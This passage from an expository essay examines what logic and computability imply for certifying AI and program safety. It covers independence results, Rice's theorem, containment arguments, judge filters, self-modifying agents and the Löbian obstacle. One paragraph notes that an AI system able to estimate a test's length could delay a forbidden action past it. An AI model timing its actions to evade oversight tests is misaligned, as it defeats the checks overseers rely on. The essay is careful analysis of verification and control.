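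The same applies to relative consistency. A proof of "if T is consistent, so is T with φ" yields a proof of "if T is consistent, then φ". Anyone who accepts that T is consistent must then accept that the program is safe, in the narrow sense of φ, even if T cannot prove φ. Most mathematicians would readily grant that PA and ZFC are consistent, but the consistency of a new specification can be far less certain.

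### A program that searches for a contradiction

Let P be a program that goes through all strings of symbols in order of length and checks whether each one is a ZFC proof of "0 = 1". If it finds such a proof, it performs a harmful action. Otherwise it moves on to the next string.

P acts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent, and basic arithmetic is enough to prove this. We assume from now on that ZFC is consistent, so P never acts.

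The statement "P acts" is nevertheless consistent with ZFC. If it were not, ZFC would prove that P never acts, and so would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. This relative consistency proof assumes only that ZFC is consistent, yet "P acts" is false.

By the completeness theorem, some structure satisfies both ZFC and "P acts". But for each ordinary whole number n (0, 1, 2 and so on), ZFC proves that P does not act at step n. The structure's "whole numbers" must therefore include extra objects that come after all the ordinary ones, and P acts at one of these. The "proof" of a contradiction that P finds there also has one of these extra numbers as its length, so nobody could write it down.

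The statement that P never acts is true. Under one further assumption, ZFC cannot prove the corresponding conditional, "if ZFC is consistent, then so is Z⁺", where Z⁺ is ZFC with the added axiom "P never acts".

1. Suppose ZFC proves "if ZFC is consistent, so is Z⁺".
2. Z⁺ proves everything that ZFC proves, so it proves this conditional too.
3. Z⁺ has "P never acts" as an axiom, so it also proves that ZFC is consistent.
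4. Z⁺ therefore proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.

So if Z⁺ is consistent, ZFC does not prove the conditional. This extra assumption, that Z⁺ is consistent, amounts to assuming that ZFC does not prove the false statement "P acts". It does not follow from the consistency of ZFC, because a consistent theory can prove false statements of the form "there is a step at which …". The assumption is also necessary, because if ZFC proved "P acts", it would refute the conditional's premise, "ZFC is consistent", and so trivially prove the conditional.

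So for P, the false claim of harm is easier to prove consistent than the true claim of safety. A reviewer who took a consistency proof as a sign that a claim is probably true would wrongly rank the claim of harm above the claim of safety.

*Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) transfers the same example to physics. It starts from a Turing machine that halts exactly when ZFC is inconsistent and converts it into a set of square tiles whose edges must match. The tiles can cover the infinite plane exactly when the machine never halts. The paper then converts the tiles into local energy rules for a two-dimensional lattice. The lattice is "frustration-free", meaning that all the rules can be satisfied at once, exactly when the tiling exists. If ZFC is consistent, the lattice is frustration-free, but ZFC cannot prove it.

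Other programs lack this imbalance between the two claims. *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) describes a machine that lists the theorems of a theory and stops if it finds the theorem that the machine itself never stops. In a refinement that goes back to J. Barkley Rosser, a program R searches the proofs of ZFC for a proof of either "R never acts" or "R acts". If R first finds a proof that it never acts, it acts, and if it first finds a proof that it acts, it stops without acting.

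In either case, ZFC could prove from R's finite run the opposite of what R had found, and so would be inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, R therefore finds neither proof and never acts. Both "R acts" and "R never acts" are consistent with ZFC, and this time the only assumption is that ZFC is consistent. *Turing universality, computability, and incompleteness in hypergraph Turán theory* (2026) converts a Rosser-type sentence into an input for a machine, and ZFC proves that the sentence is equivalent to the machine never halting on that input.

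### A response claim that is consistent and false

A response property can be consistent and false. Suppose a program Q, a variant of P, starts the search for a contradiction in ZFC whenever it receives a request, and answers only when the search succeeds. If ZFC is consistent, Q never answers. But the claim that Q eventually answers every request is consistent with ZFC, for the same reason that "P acts" is.

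The proof of the theorem breaks down here at line 2, because no finite run can show that Q will never answer.

A response claim can also be true without being provable. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) uses a well-known example, a sequence of functions in which each grows faster than the last. F₀(n) is n + 1, and each later function applies the previous one n + 1 times, starting from n. So F₁(2) = 5, F₂(2) = 23, and F₃(2) has about 121 million digits. The sequence continues past the finite levels to a level called ε₀, using a rule for combining earlier levels.

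If a program answers request n by computing F at level ε₀ for n, it eventually answers every request. PA proves this for each individual request, and Freund and Pakhomov show that the length of the proofs grows only polynomially with n, although the runs soon become too long for any computer. But PA cannot prove that the program answers all requests, so the false statement "some request never gets an answer" is consistent with PA.

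Adding a deadline removes the difficulty, because it turns the response claim into a "never" statement. The deadline may depend on the request, as long as it is computable in advance.

| Property of a fixed program | What reveals a violation | If it is consistent with T, must it be true? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No harm within 1,000 steps | A run of at most 1,000 steps | Yes, and T proves it |
| Never any harm | Some finite run | Yes, but T may be unable to prove it |
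| An answer to every request within 1,000 steps | Some finite run | Yes, but T may be unable to prove it |
| An answer to every request eventually | No finite run, in general | No |
| Harm at some step | No finite run, in general | No |

### Why forcing and inner models do not help

Forcing and Gödel's universe L provide structures that disagree about the continuum hypothesis, but they cannot do so for a statement about a program.

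A statement about a program's run is a statement about whole numbers, addition and multiplication. Forcing adds sets to a structure M, but it adds no whole numbers and doesn't change their sums or products. L leaves out many sets but keeps all the whole numbers. So the statement that a given program never acts has the same truth value in M, in its enlargement by forcing and in its version of L. Logicians call such statements absolute between these structures.

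Absoluteness also lets us remove some assumptions from a safety proof. Suppose someone proves a program safe using the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis. Translating the proof into L, as in Gödel's relative consistency proof, turns every axiom into a theorem of ZF and the conclusion into "the program is safe in L". Since L has the same whole numbers as the full universe of sets, ZF proves that the program is safe without either assumption.

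Proving that a property of a program is independent requires structures whose whole numbers differ, like the one in which P acts at an extra step. Gödel's theorem provides these structures. The usual way to show that ZFC cannot prove a program safe is to show that the program's safety would imply that ZFC is consistent.

### How small such a program can be

Researchers have found very small machines that do the same job as P, which may look like a large and contrived piece of software. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) described the first explicit one, which has 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the records since then, including the following.

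| States | Date | Discoverer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with use of ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

Yedidia and Aaronson expected a direct search through the theorems of ZFC to need many states, so their 7,910-state machine instead looks for a counterexample to a statement about graphs by the logician Harvey Friedman. Friedman says the statement implies the consistency of a theory stronger than ZFC, but he has not published a proof, so the result depends on more than the consistency of ZFC.

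O'Rear's machines search directly for a contradiction and are much smaller. In comments on these records, Ligocki and House explain that the machines from O'Rear's to Wade's omit ZF's axiom of regularity, which is roughly the claim that sets are built up in stages. Writing down fewer axioms takes fewer states. The machines still halt if and only if ZFC is inconsistent, because of two relative consistency proofs. If ZF without regularity is consistent, then so is ZF, by a translation that restricts to the sets built in stages. If ZF is consistent, then so is ZFC, by the translation into L.

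A mistake in a machine's table would invalidate its record. Ligocki and House knew of no formal verification for any of the machines down to 432 states and warn that minor bugs are possible. The machines with 254, 230 and 215 states have proofs that the proof assistant Rocq can check. People used the AI system Claude to help write all three.

These machines also limit what ZFC can prove about the busy beaver numbers. BB(n) is the largest number of steps an n-state machine can take from a blank tape before it halts. Anyone who knew BB(215) could in principle run the 215-state machine for that many steps. If it was still running after that, it would never halt, and ZFC would be consistent. So if ZFC is consistent and proves no false statements about halting, it cannot prove the value of BB(215). PA cannot prove it either, because ZFC proves everything PA does.

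BB(5) is 47,176,870, and a proof in Rocq confirms it. Rocq is in some respects stronger than ZF, but according to BusyBeaverWiki this proof uses no technique beyond ZF. The smallest n for which ZFC cannot settle BB(n) is therefore from 6 to 215. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that it is at most 20. After new results on six-state machines, he suggested in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that it may be 7, 8 or 9. If he is right, a program too small to do anything useful can have a "never" property that ZFC cannot settle.

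### Finite systems and the length of proofs

None of this can happen to a system that is finite in every respect. Suppose a trained network with fixed weights classifies greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, each with 256 possible brightness levels. It has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. Suppose also that the computer arithmetic is fixed, including rounding and the order of addition. Then each input leads to one finite calculation, and T proves its result. A statement such as "the network never gives output 7 when the top half of the image is black" is therefore either provable or refutable in T, by going through the inputs one at a time.

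The same is true of a controller with finite memory that runs forever, provided that its inputs at each step come from a finite list. It has only finitely many memory states, so we can list every transition between them and use the list to decide response properties as well as "never" properties. No such property is independent of T, so the only question is whether a proof is short enough for anyone to find and check.

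Gödel pointed out in 1936 that the length of a proof can depend enormously on the axioms. Some statements provable in a theory of arithmetic have much shorter proofs in a suitable stronger theory. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, there are statements with a k-line proof in the stronger theory whose shortest proof in the weaker theory has at least f(k) lines.

Finite consistency statements make this speed-up precise. Con_T(n) is the statement that no proof in T with at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. If T is consistent, each such statement can be proved by checking all candidate proofs with up to n symbols, but the number of candidates is exponential in n. In 1979 Friedman proved that any proof of Con_T(n) in T has at least nᵋ symbols, for some fixed ε > 0, and asked whether T has proofs of polynomial length. Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016)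 reviews this work and his own positive answer to Friedman's question.

The lower bound adapts Gödel's original argument, using a sentence that states of itself that it has no proof in T with at most n symbols. If it had such a proof, T could also refute it by verifying that proof, so T would be inconsistent. The sentence is therefore true, so every proof of it has more than n symbols. But T can derive the sentence from Con_T(m) with a short proof, where m is only polynomially larger than n. So Con_T(m) cannot have a very short proof either.

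The polynomial proofs use partial definitions of truth instead of checking the candidates one by one. T cannot define truth for all its formulas at once, but it can define truth for formulas of limited complexity. It can then prove that every line of a proof with at most n symbols is true, so no such proof ends in "0 = 1". *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) shows how Gödel's second theorem follows from the lower bound. If T proved its own consistency, it could prove each Con_T(n) by substituting the number n into the general statement. That proof's length would grow only like the logarithm of n, which is less than nᵋ for large n.

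The same substitution explains the speed-up. If we add the consistency of T as an axiom, a proof of Con_T(n) for n = 10¹⁰⁰ needs only a fixed amount of text plus n itself, which takes 333 binary digits. In T alone, the length of the shortest proof grows at least as fast as a power of n.

P's bounded safety property has a short proof even without the new axiom. P goes through strings in order of length, so in N steps it can reach only strings of length up to roughly log N. Pudlák's upper bound therefore gives a ZFC proof that P does not act within N steps. The length of this proof is polynomial in log N, which makes it far shorter than a record of the run.

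Much less is known about how efficiently a theory can prove finite consistency statements about a stronger one. Let T′ be T plus the axiom that T is consistent. T can prove each finite consistency statement about T′ by brute force, but *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) notes that these proofs have exponential length and conjectures that none of polynomial length exist. Nobody is likely to prove this conjecture soon, because it would imply that P ≠ NP, the best-known open conjecture in computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, and NP is the class of those whose "yes" answers have short evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

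Adding an axiom that PA cannot prove does not always make the proofs long. Freund and Pakhomov study slow consistency, a consistency axiom for PA that is weaker than the usual one but still unprovable in PA. PA has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency statements for PA together with this axiom.

If the conjecture is right, it also limits how far a proof can reassure a sceptic. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a hypothetical sceptic who finds only statements about numbers of feasible size meaningful and trusts some modest system of reasoning. A proof in that system might rule out contradictions in PA only up to a length much shorter than the proof. The sceptic could then reasonably reply that a somewhat longer search might still find a contradiction.

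These lower bounds concern statements about proofs and do not give a minimum length for a safety proof about any particular network. Complexity theory does suggest that some networks have no short safety proof. A single input can show that a network has a harmful output, but evidence that it has none must cover every input. Networks can imitate arbitrary logic circuits, so if one proof system gave every safe network a proof of polynomial length, every logical formula with no solution would also have a short proof that it has none. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in the 1970s that this would make NP equal to coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have short evidence. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ. A particular network may still have a short proof, for instance if a simple bound on its weights excludes the harmful output.

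## What no checker can certify

Alan Turing's work from the 1930s implies that no checker that has to work on the text of any program it receives can always be right about whether a program is safe. A proof that one program is safe can use anything special about that program. The conclusion in some papers that nobody can prove an advanced AI system safe therefore does not follow from Turing's work.

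### From halting to harm

Suppose a program D could always tell whether a given program halts on a given input. We could then write a program G that takes the text of a program p and uses D to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text. G loops forever if D outputs "halts", and halts if D outputs "never halts". When G runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what D predicts. This contradicts the assumption that D is always right, so D cannot exist.

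We can run a program and report if it halts. This eventually confirms every program that halts and never gives a wrong answer. But no procedure can do the same for every program that never halts. If one existed, we could alternate between steps of the two procedures until one gave an answer, which would solve the halting problem.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, translate the halting problem into a question about harm. They assume a routine, HarmHumans, that harms people and finishes in finite time. Given any program T and input I, they build a new program that runs T on I and then runs HarmHumans. T has no connection to the outside world and cannot harm anyone itself, so the new program causes harm exactly when T halts on I. A checker that could always tell whether a program causes harm would therefore solve the halting problem.

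The same argument works for almost any property. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no algorithm can always tell whether a program has a given property, provided that the property depends only on what the program computes and that some programs have it and others don't. The proof assumes that a program that loops forever on every input lacks the property. If it has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead. Let q be a program that has the property. A program that runs T on I, ignores the result, and then behaves like q has the property exactly when T halts on I. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of a password checker, since no algorithm can always tell whether a program accepts exactly one input.

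Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. A checker can easily tell whether a program has more than 100 lines, or whether the instruction for a forbidden action appears in it. If the instruction is absent and the program has no other way to perform the action, the program is safe.

### All programs and one program

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that nobody can contain a superintelligent machine. They assume that such a machine can simulate any program on any input, and that its language includes a procedure called HarmHumans. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can tell, for every input, whether the machine will cause harm.

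However, their definition of containment is demanding. A control must block the machine when it would cause harm and must allow it to run otherwise. The theorem does not exclude a control that also blocks some harmless runs. For instance, a control that disables HarmHumans altogether prevents all the harm that the theorem is about. (Real harm is rarely a single instruction that one can disable, but that is a problem of specification and has nothing to do with halting.)

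The theorem also does not show that any particular program lacks a safety proof. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* uses busy beavers to illustrate how hard such questions are, and reports that about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. The Rocq proof of the value of BB(5) has since settled all of them, even though the halting problem remains undecidable in general. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that powerful AI systems cannot be contained, but it too notes that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result only for arbitrary programs.

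*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. But a program that can run any other program may still have properties that are easy to prove. For example, if such a program passes every output through a filter that deletes the word "password", it never outputs that word, however complicated its other behaviour is.

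### What finite evidence can confirm

In a single-author preprint built largely from classical results, Pérez-Acle examines the checker's task in more detail. A gatekeeper receives programs from an AI assistant and may read their code and run them for any length of time. Its rulebook is a procedure that takes a program and a proposed certificate and always finishes with "accept" or "reject". A certificate that a program performs a forbidden action could be the number of the step at which it does so. The search for a certificate may go on forever, though.

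A rulebook for safe programs is sound if it accepts certificates only for safe programs, and complete if it accepts at least one certificate for every safe program. We say that evidence confirms a category of programs if the category has a rulebook that is both sound and complete.

Running a program until it performs a forbidden action confirms that it is unsafe, but no sound method can confirm the safety of every safe program. A program that runs another program T on input I and then performs the forbidden action is safe exactly when T never halts on I. A sound and complete proof system for safety would therefore confirm every case of non-halting, which no algorithm can do.

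Confidentiality is harder to certify. It requires a program that holds a secret bit to publish the same values whether the bit is 0 or 1. An observer sees the values and their order but not their timing, and cannot distinguish a program that has stopped from one that is still running. No kind of evidence can confirm all the programs that keep the secret, and none can confirm all those that leak it. The same is true of the response property, which requires a program to eventually answer every request. Pérez-Acle proves this with four constructions.

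| Category | Program built from T and I | What it does if T never halts on I |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps the secret | Runs T on I, then publishes the secret bit | Publishes nothing in either case |
| Leaks the secret | Publishes 0 at once if the bit is 0. If the bit is 1, runs T on I first and then publishes 0 | Publishes 0 only if the bit is 0 |
| Answers every request | On request n, runs T on I for n steps. Loops forever if T has halted, and answers otherwise | Answers every request |
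| Leaves a request unanswered | On any request, runs T on I, then answers | Answers no request |

Each program belongs to its category if T never halts on I, and to the opposite category if T halts. A sound and complete rulebook for any of the four categories would therefore confirm every case where T never halts on I.

Pérez-Acle also characterises the categories of visible behaviour that evidence does confirm. For each of these, an algorithm can list finite records of events such that a program belongs to the category exactly when its behaviour includes one of the records. Performing a forbidden action is such a category, since nothing a program does later can remove the action from the record. Every rule must either permit or forbid a program that never does anything visible, but no finite record distinguishes that program from one that is about to act. Evidence therefore never confirms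 that a program belongs to whichever category, permitted or forbidden, contains the silent program.

This suggests writing requirements that a finite record can confirm, such as that a program publishes a signed statement before it does anything else. Evidence cannot in general confirm that a program never acts without permission.

One of the preprint's examples is a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, unproved for more than 250 years, is that no such number exists, so the program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, and the program passes every test of up to a million steps. As with any "never" property of a fixed program, a proof that this program's safety is consistent with PA would show that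 the program is safe.

Pérez-Acle ran the same tests on a program that searches for a counterexample to the false claim that every square is below one million, and the tests detected the violation at step 1,001. The tests can detect violations, but only those that happen before the test ends.

### A safe program that the rulebook misses

Any sound rulebook for certifying programs as safe fails to certify some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct such a program. Let V be the rulebook's procedure for checking certificates. The program q does the following.

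1. Go through all possible certificates in order.
2. Use V to check whether each one certifies that q is safe.
3. If one does, perform the forbidden action.

Kleene's recursion theorem allows q to use its own text in line 2. If V accepted a certificate for q, q would perform the forbidden action, and V would have certified an unsafe program. V is sound, so it accepts no certificate for q. The search therefore never ends, and q is safe.

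The text of q consists of V and a fixed amount of extra code, so q is only a constant number of bits longer than V. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple rulebooks of 64 to 409 characters, and the extra code took 938 to 949 characters. None of the rulebooks certified its q, and no q acted in 100,000 steps.

We have just proved that q is safe, assuming that V is sound. Anyone who trusts V can make that assumption. They could add q to the rulebook as a special case, but the enlarged rulebook would still be unable to certify some other safe program.

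Similar programs exist for confidentiality and for response, the property that a program answers every request. The printed proof for response needs a small repair. Its program q is supposed to answer if it finds no certificate, but it would never answer if it had to search through all the certificates first. The proof works if q checks only the first n certificates on request n.

### Deadlines

A checker can determine whether a program performs a forbidden action within T steps by running it for T steps. Pérez-Acle adapts Turing's argument to show that no method that is always right can be faster by more than a constant factor. Given a checker, one can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to act before step T, the checker's prediction is wrong. The program's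 text grows only with the number of digits in T, so even when T is very large, a very short program can force the checker to run for most of the T steps.

Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers, with eight budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the whole budget was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time about the programs written to defeat them. One of these seven ran the program for half the budget, and another searched the program's text for the forbidden instruction.

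The result also shows how much time and memory it can take to check a finite machine, even though every question about its safety is decidable. A machine with m bits of memory can run for up to 2ᵐ steps before it repeats a state. A checker that is right about all such machines needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some of them, or about 10³⁰ steps when m is 100. It also needs at least nearly m bits of memory, so it cannot be much smaller than the machines it checks.

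These lower bounds apply to checkers that must return "safe" or "unsafe" for every program. A checker that may return "unknown" can be much faster.

### Lists that leave out some safe programs

A gatekeeper rarely has to admit every safe program. Suppose it must admit certain safe programs and may admit or refuse the other safe ones. It then needs a list that includes every program it must admit and no unsafe ones. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a decision exists exactly when membership in some such list is decidable. If the gatekeeper may keep some programs waiting forever, it only needs such a list for which evidence can confirm that each member belongs.

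For example, a checker might have to admit every program that consists of two instructions, one that loads a number and one that returns it. The checker can recognise these programs from their text, and all of them are safe. The Linux kernel's verifier for small extension programs, known as eBPF programs, is a more useful example. It admits only programs it can prove safe and refuses the rest, including some that are safe.

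Such a list may leave out a large share of the safe programs. Pérez-Acle considered all systems of a simple kind with three, four or five states, and listed only those whose descriptions do not contain the forbidden action. The list included 71.9% of the safe systems with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. Exact methods exist for systems this small, so the omissions come from the crude listing rule, not from undecidability.

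### What random programs show

The theorems do not show how often a test would be wrong about ordinary programs. To estimate this, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine with a few number registers, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. Pérez-Acle then compared the results of short tests with the true status of each program whose status could be known for certain, either because a run halted or repeated itself or because of some feature of the program's text. The error counts exclude the remaining programs.

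About 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. A test of 8 steps caught every unsafe program with 4 instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. For the longest programs, a test of 16 steps missed 2.9% and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%. A test of 64 steps missed two unsafe programs in the whole sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

Longer tests did not eliminate the errors about confidentiality. Every test of 64 steps or more wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. The 4,096-step test still wrongly rejected 5,434 programs. Each of these programs publishes the same endless sequence whether the secret bit is 0 or 1, but at a speed that depends on the bit. Whenever the test stops, one run has published more values than the other, so the test finds a difference.

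These figures describe randomly generated programs. A programmer could evade a 128-step test with a loop that counts down from 63 and then performs the forbidden action. By the preprint's formula for such loops, the action comes at step 2 × 63 + 3 = 129. The random programs could use only the constants 0 to 7, and a simple countdown from 7 ends at step 17. An AI system could choose a suitable number just as easily as the programmer if it could determine or estimate the test's length. The experiment also left out programs whose status it could not settle, which would include any with very late violations.

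So the fact that tests missed no violations at 128 steps is evidence about accidental violations in short random code. It does not bound how often a test would miss a violation that someone had deliberately delayed.

### Does generality rule out certification?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that the limits on checkers show that certifiable safety and general intelligence conflict. Rice's theorem rules out a universal checker for programs with unlimited inputs. Gumbau Mezquita uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 to answer the objection that real computers are finite.

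Gödel's completeness theorem shows that every first-order statement true in all structures has a proof, so an algorithm can list these statements by listing all proofs. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the first-order statements that are true in every finite structure. For any Turing machine, one can write a first-order statement that describes a complete run ending in a halt. Some finite structure satisfies this statement exactly when the machine halts, so its negation is true in every finite structure exactly when the machine never halts. An algorithm that listed all statements of this kind would therefore confirm every case of a machine not halting, which no algorithm can do.

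This theorem is about all finite structures at once, whereas an engineer usually wants to know about one machine. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can settle any question about a single finite structure, although the search may take far too long. All finite structures matter because a system that rewrites itself might turn into any of them.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method for proving every statement that is true in all finite structures, but a particular statement may still have a short proof. In the kitchen robot's specification, for example, S follows from A1, A2 and A3 in every structure, finite or infinite, and the proof takes five lines.

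Gumbau Mezquita's argument about systems that rewrite themselves has the same weakness. It applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe, or staying unsafe, after the next modification. If a modification can make some safe program unsafe, then under mild conditions no algorithm can tell for every program whether the modification will change its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that eventually stops changing what it computes can have a lasting guarantee, and that such a system is no longer general.

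A small example shows that this conclusion does not follow. Suppose that a program is safe if it answers every input and never answers 7, and that each modification adds 1 to all its answers. A program that always answers 6 is safe now and unsafe after the next modification, so the theorem applies. But a program that starts by always answering 8 will then answer 9, 10, 11 and so on, so it changes at every step and never answers 7. This program is not a general intelligence, but the paper's proof doesn't use any facts about intelligence, so if the proof were valid, it would work for this program too.

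Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI system cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, because a supervisor that can follow everything a general system does must be general itself and would need its own supervisor. But checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The first system could supply a proof with each modification, and a small fixed program could check it without being intelligent. The paper discusses this arrangement separately and objects that the system would have to give up safe actions whose proofs are too long, which is a real drawback.

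The paper's conclusion is more cautious than its title. It leaves open, as an empirical question, whether any particular system will ever become unsafe without the verifier detecting it.

### Systems built to halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same theorems and recommends that engineers build AI systems from components they have proved safe, combined only by operations they have proved preserve safety, instead of trying to check an arbitrary system. It also recommends making sure that the system always halts.

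An ordinary neural network meets the last condition, because it performs a fixed number of operations. As with the earlier image classifier, a checker could in principle try every input, but this is rarely practical. Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable limit on running time. Even at one step per input, that limit would allow inputs of only 80 bits, or ten characters of plain text.

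They therefore prefer a filter. A second program, the judge, examines each output of the network. If the judge approves the output, the system returns it. Otherwise, the system returns a fixed answer that the judge is known to approve. The system then never returns an output that the judge would reject, and the proof does not depend on what the network has learned. But the difficulty is now in the judge, which must always halt and whose approval must mean that the output is safe. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this is the main problem in practice.

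The guarantee also covers only one output at a time. A language model that runs in a loop, with tools and a memory, may never halt even if each call to the model does. Melo and colleagues propose two remedies: a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps, and a penalty that grows with running time until it exceeds any reward. The counter works whatever the model does, but the penalty works only if the system acts to maximise its reward minus the penalty. Melo and colleagues warn that a trained system may pursue some other objective.

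Requiring programs to halt is also not enough when there are infinitely many possible inputs. Pérez-Acle gives a program that takes a number n, runs T on I for n steps, and outputs 1 if T has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program halts on every input, but it outputs 0 for every n exactly when T never halts on I. So no algorithm can tell, for every program that always halts, whether it ever outputs 1. Melo and colleagues avoid this problem only by assuming that inputs have a fixed length.

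Their method of combining parts avoids these obstacles because whoever builds the system constructs the proof along with it. But it needs a proof for every part and every way of combining them, and safe parts do not always make a safe whole. For example, if one program publishes the first half of a password and another publishes the second half, neither reveals the password, but a system that runs both does.

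## Systems that must trust their own proofs

A small fixed checker can approve each modification of an AI system if the system supplies a proof that the modification is safe. But a system might replace itself with a successor that checks its own proofs. The original system would first have to prove that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, implies that it cannot prove this in general when both systems reason in the same theory.

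### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory that includes PA and whose axioms a program can list. T can express "T proves A" as the claim that some number encodes a proof of A in T. We write this claim as □A. The formula "not □(0 = 1)" then expresses that T is consistent. If T is consistent, T does not prove this formula. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as stated in the survey *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020).

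Löb's theorem is that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. T can therefore prove □A → A only for statements A that it can prove anyway, even though □A → A only expresses confidence in T's own proofs. Löb was answering Leon Henkin's question about a sentence H that asserts its own provability. T proves that H is equivalent to □H, so it proves □H → H, and by Löb's theorem it proves H.

The derivation uses three conditions, which *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) lists for theories of this kind.

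- D1: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- D2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: T proves □A → □□A.

D1 holds because checking a given proof is a finite calculation. D2 holds because adding one line to a proof of A → B and a proof of A gives a proof of B. D3 is D1 proved inside T.

Gödel's technique for self-reference also provides a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → A). In words, L is "if this sentence is provable, then A". Suppose T proves □A → A. Then T also proves each of the following lines.

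1. L → (□L → A), which is half of the equivalence.
2. □(L → (□L → A)), by D1.
3. □L → □(□L → A), by D2.
4. □L → (□□L → □A), by D2 again.
5. □L → □□L, by D3.
6. □L → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → A, from line 6 and the supposition.
8. L, from line 7 and the other half of the equivalence.
9. □L, by D1.
10. A, from lines 7 and 9.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is "0 = 1". T refutes 0 = 1, so □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to "not □(0 = 1)", which expresses T's consistency. If T proved its own consistency, it would therefore prove 0 = 1.

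### An agent that replaces itself

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to agents, meaning programs that choose actions. They were looking for agent designs that would approve successors of the same design, so that the design repeats like a tile on a floor. Under the broader definition in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), a set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them.

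Suppose an agent performs an action b only after it finds a proof in T of Safe(b), the statement that b causes no harm. It considers installing a successor that follows the same rule but searches for proofs faster. Installing the successor is itself an action, so the agent must first prove in T that the installation is safe.

1. From the successor's code, the agent proves that the successor performs b only if T proves Safe(b).
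2. The agent needs to conclude that the successor performs b only if Safe(b) is true.

The missing step is □Safe(b) → Safe(b). By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular b only if T already proves Safe(b). The problem arises even for an action known to be harmful. If T refutes Safe(b) and also proves □Safe(b) → Safe(b), then T proves that it does not prove Safe(b). Because an inconsistent theory proves everything, T would then also prove its own consistency. This is called the Löbian obstacle.

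Adding the missing step as an axiom also fails. Let T* be T plus the axiom □A → A for every sentence A, where □A now means that A is provable in T* itself. When A is 0 = 1, this axiom states that T* is consistent. T* therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

The agent could avoid the problem by working out every action the successor will take and proving each one safe, but then it would gain little from a faster successor. Demski and colleagues credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with the "Vingean Principle", that results about tiling must allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do. The agent could also show that the successor cannot cause harm, for example because its code lacks the relevant instruction. The problem arises only when the argument for safety depends on the successor's proofs being correct.

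### A chain of weaker theories

A theory can include axioms stating that whatever a weaker theory proves is true. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic (PA), and let each Tₖ₊₁ be Tₖ plus these axioms about Tₖ, one for each formula. An agent that reasons in T₃ can approve a successor that reasons in T₂, which can approve one that reasons in T₁, and so on down to T₀, where the agent can't approve another successor by this argument. Starting from T₁₀₀₀ allows a thousand replacements, but each successor can prove less than its predecessor.

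The chain can continue past the finite levels, for example with a theory that contains all the Tₖ and proves each of them sound. But its first successor must use one particular Tₖ, which leaves only k more replacements. Every descending sequence of such levels is finite, however high it starts.

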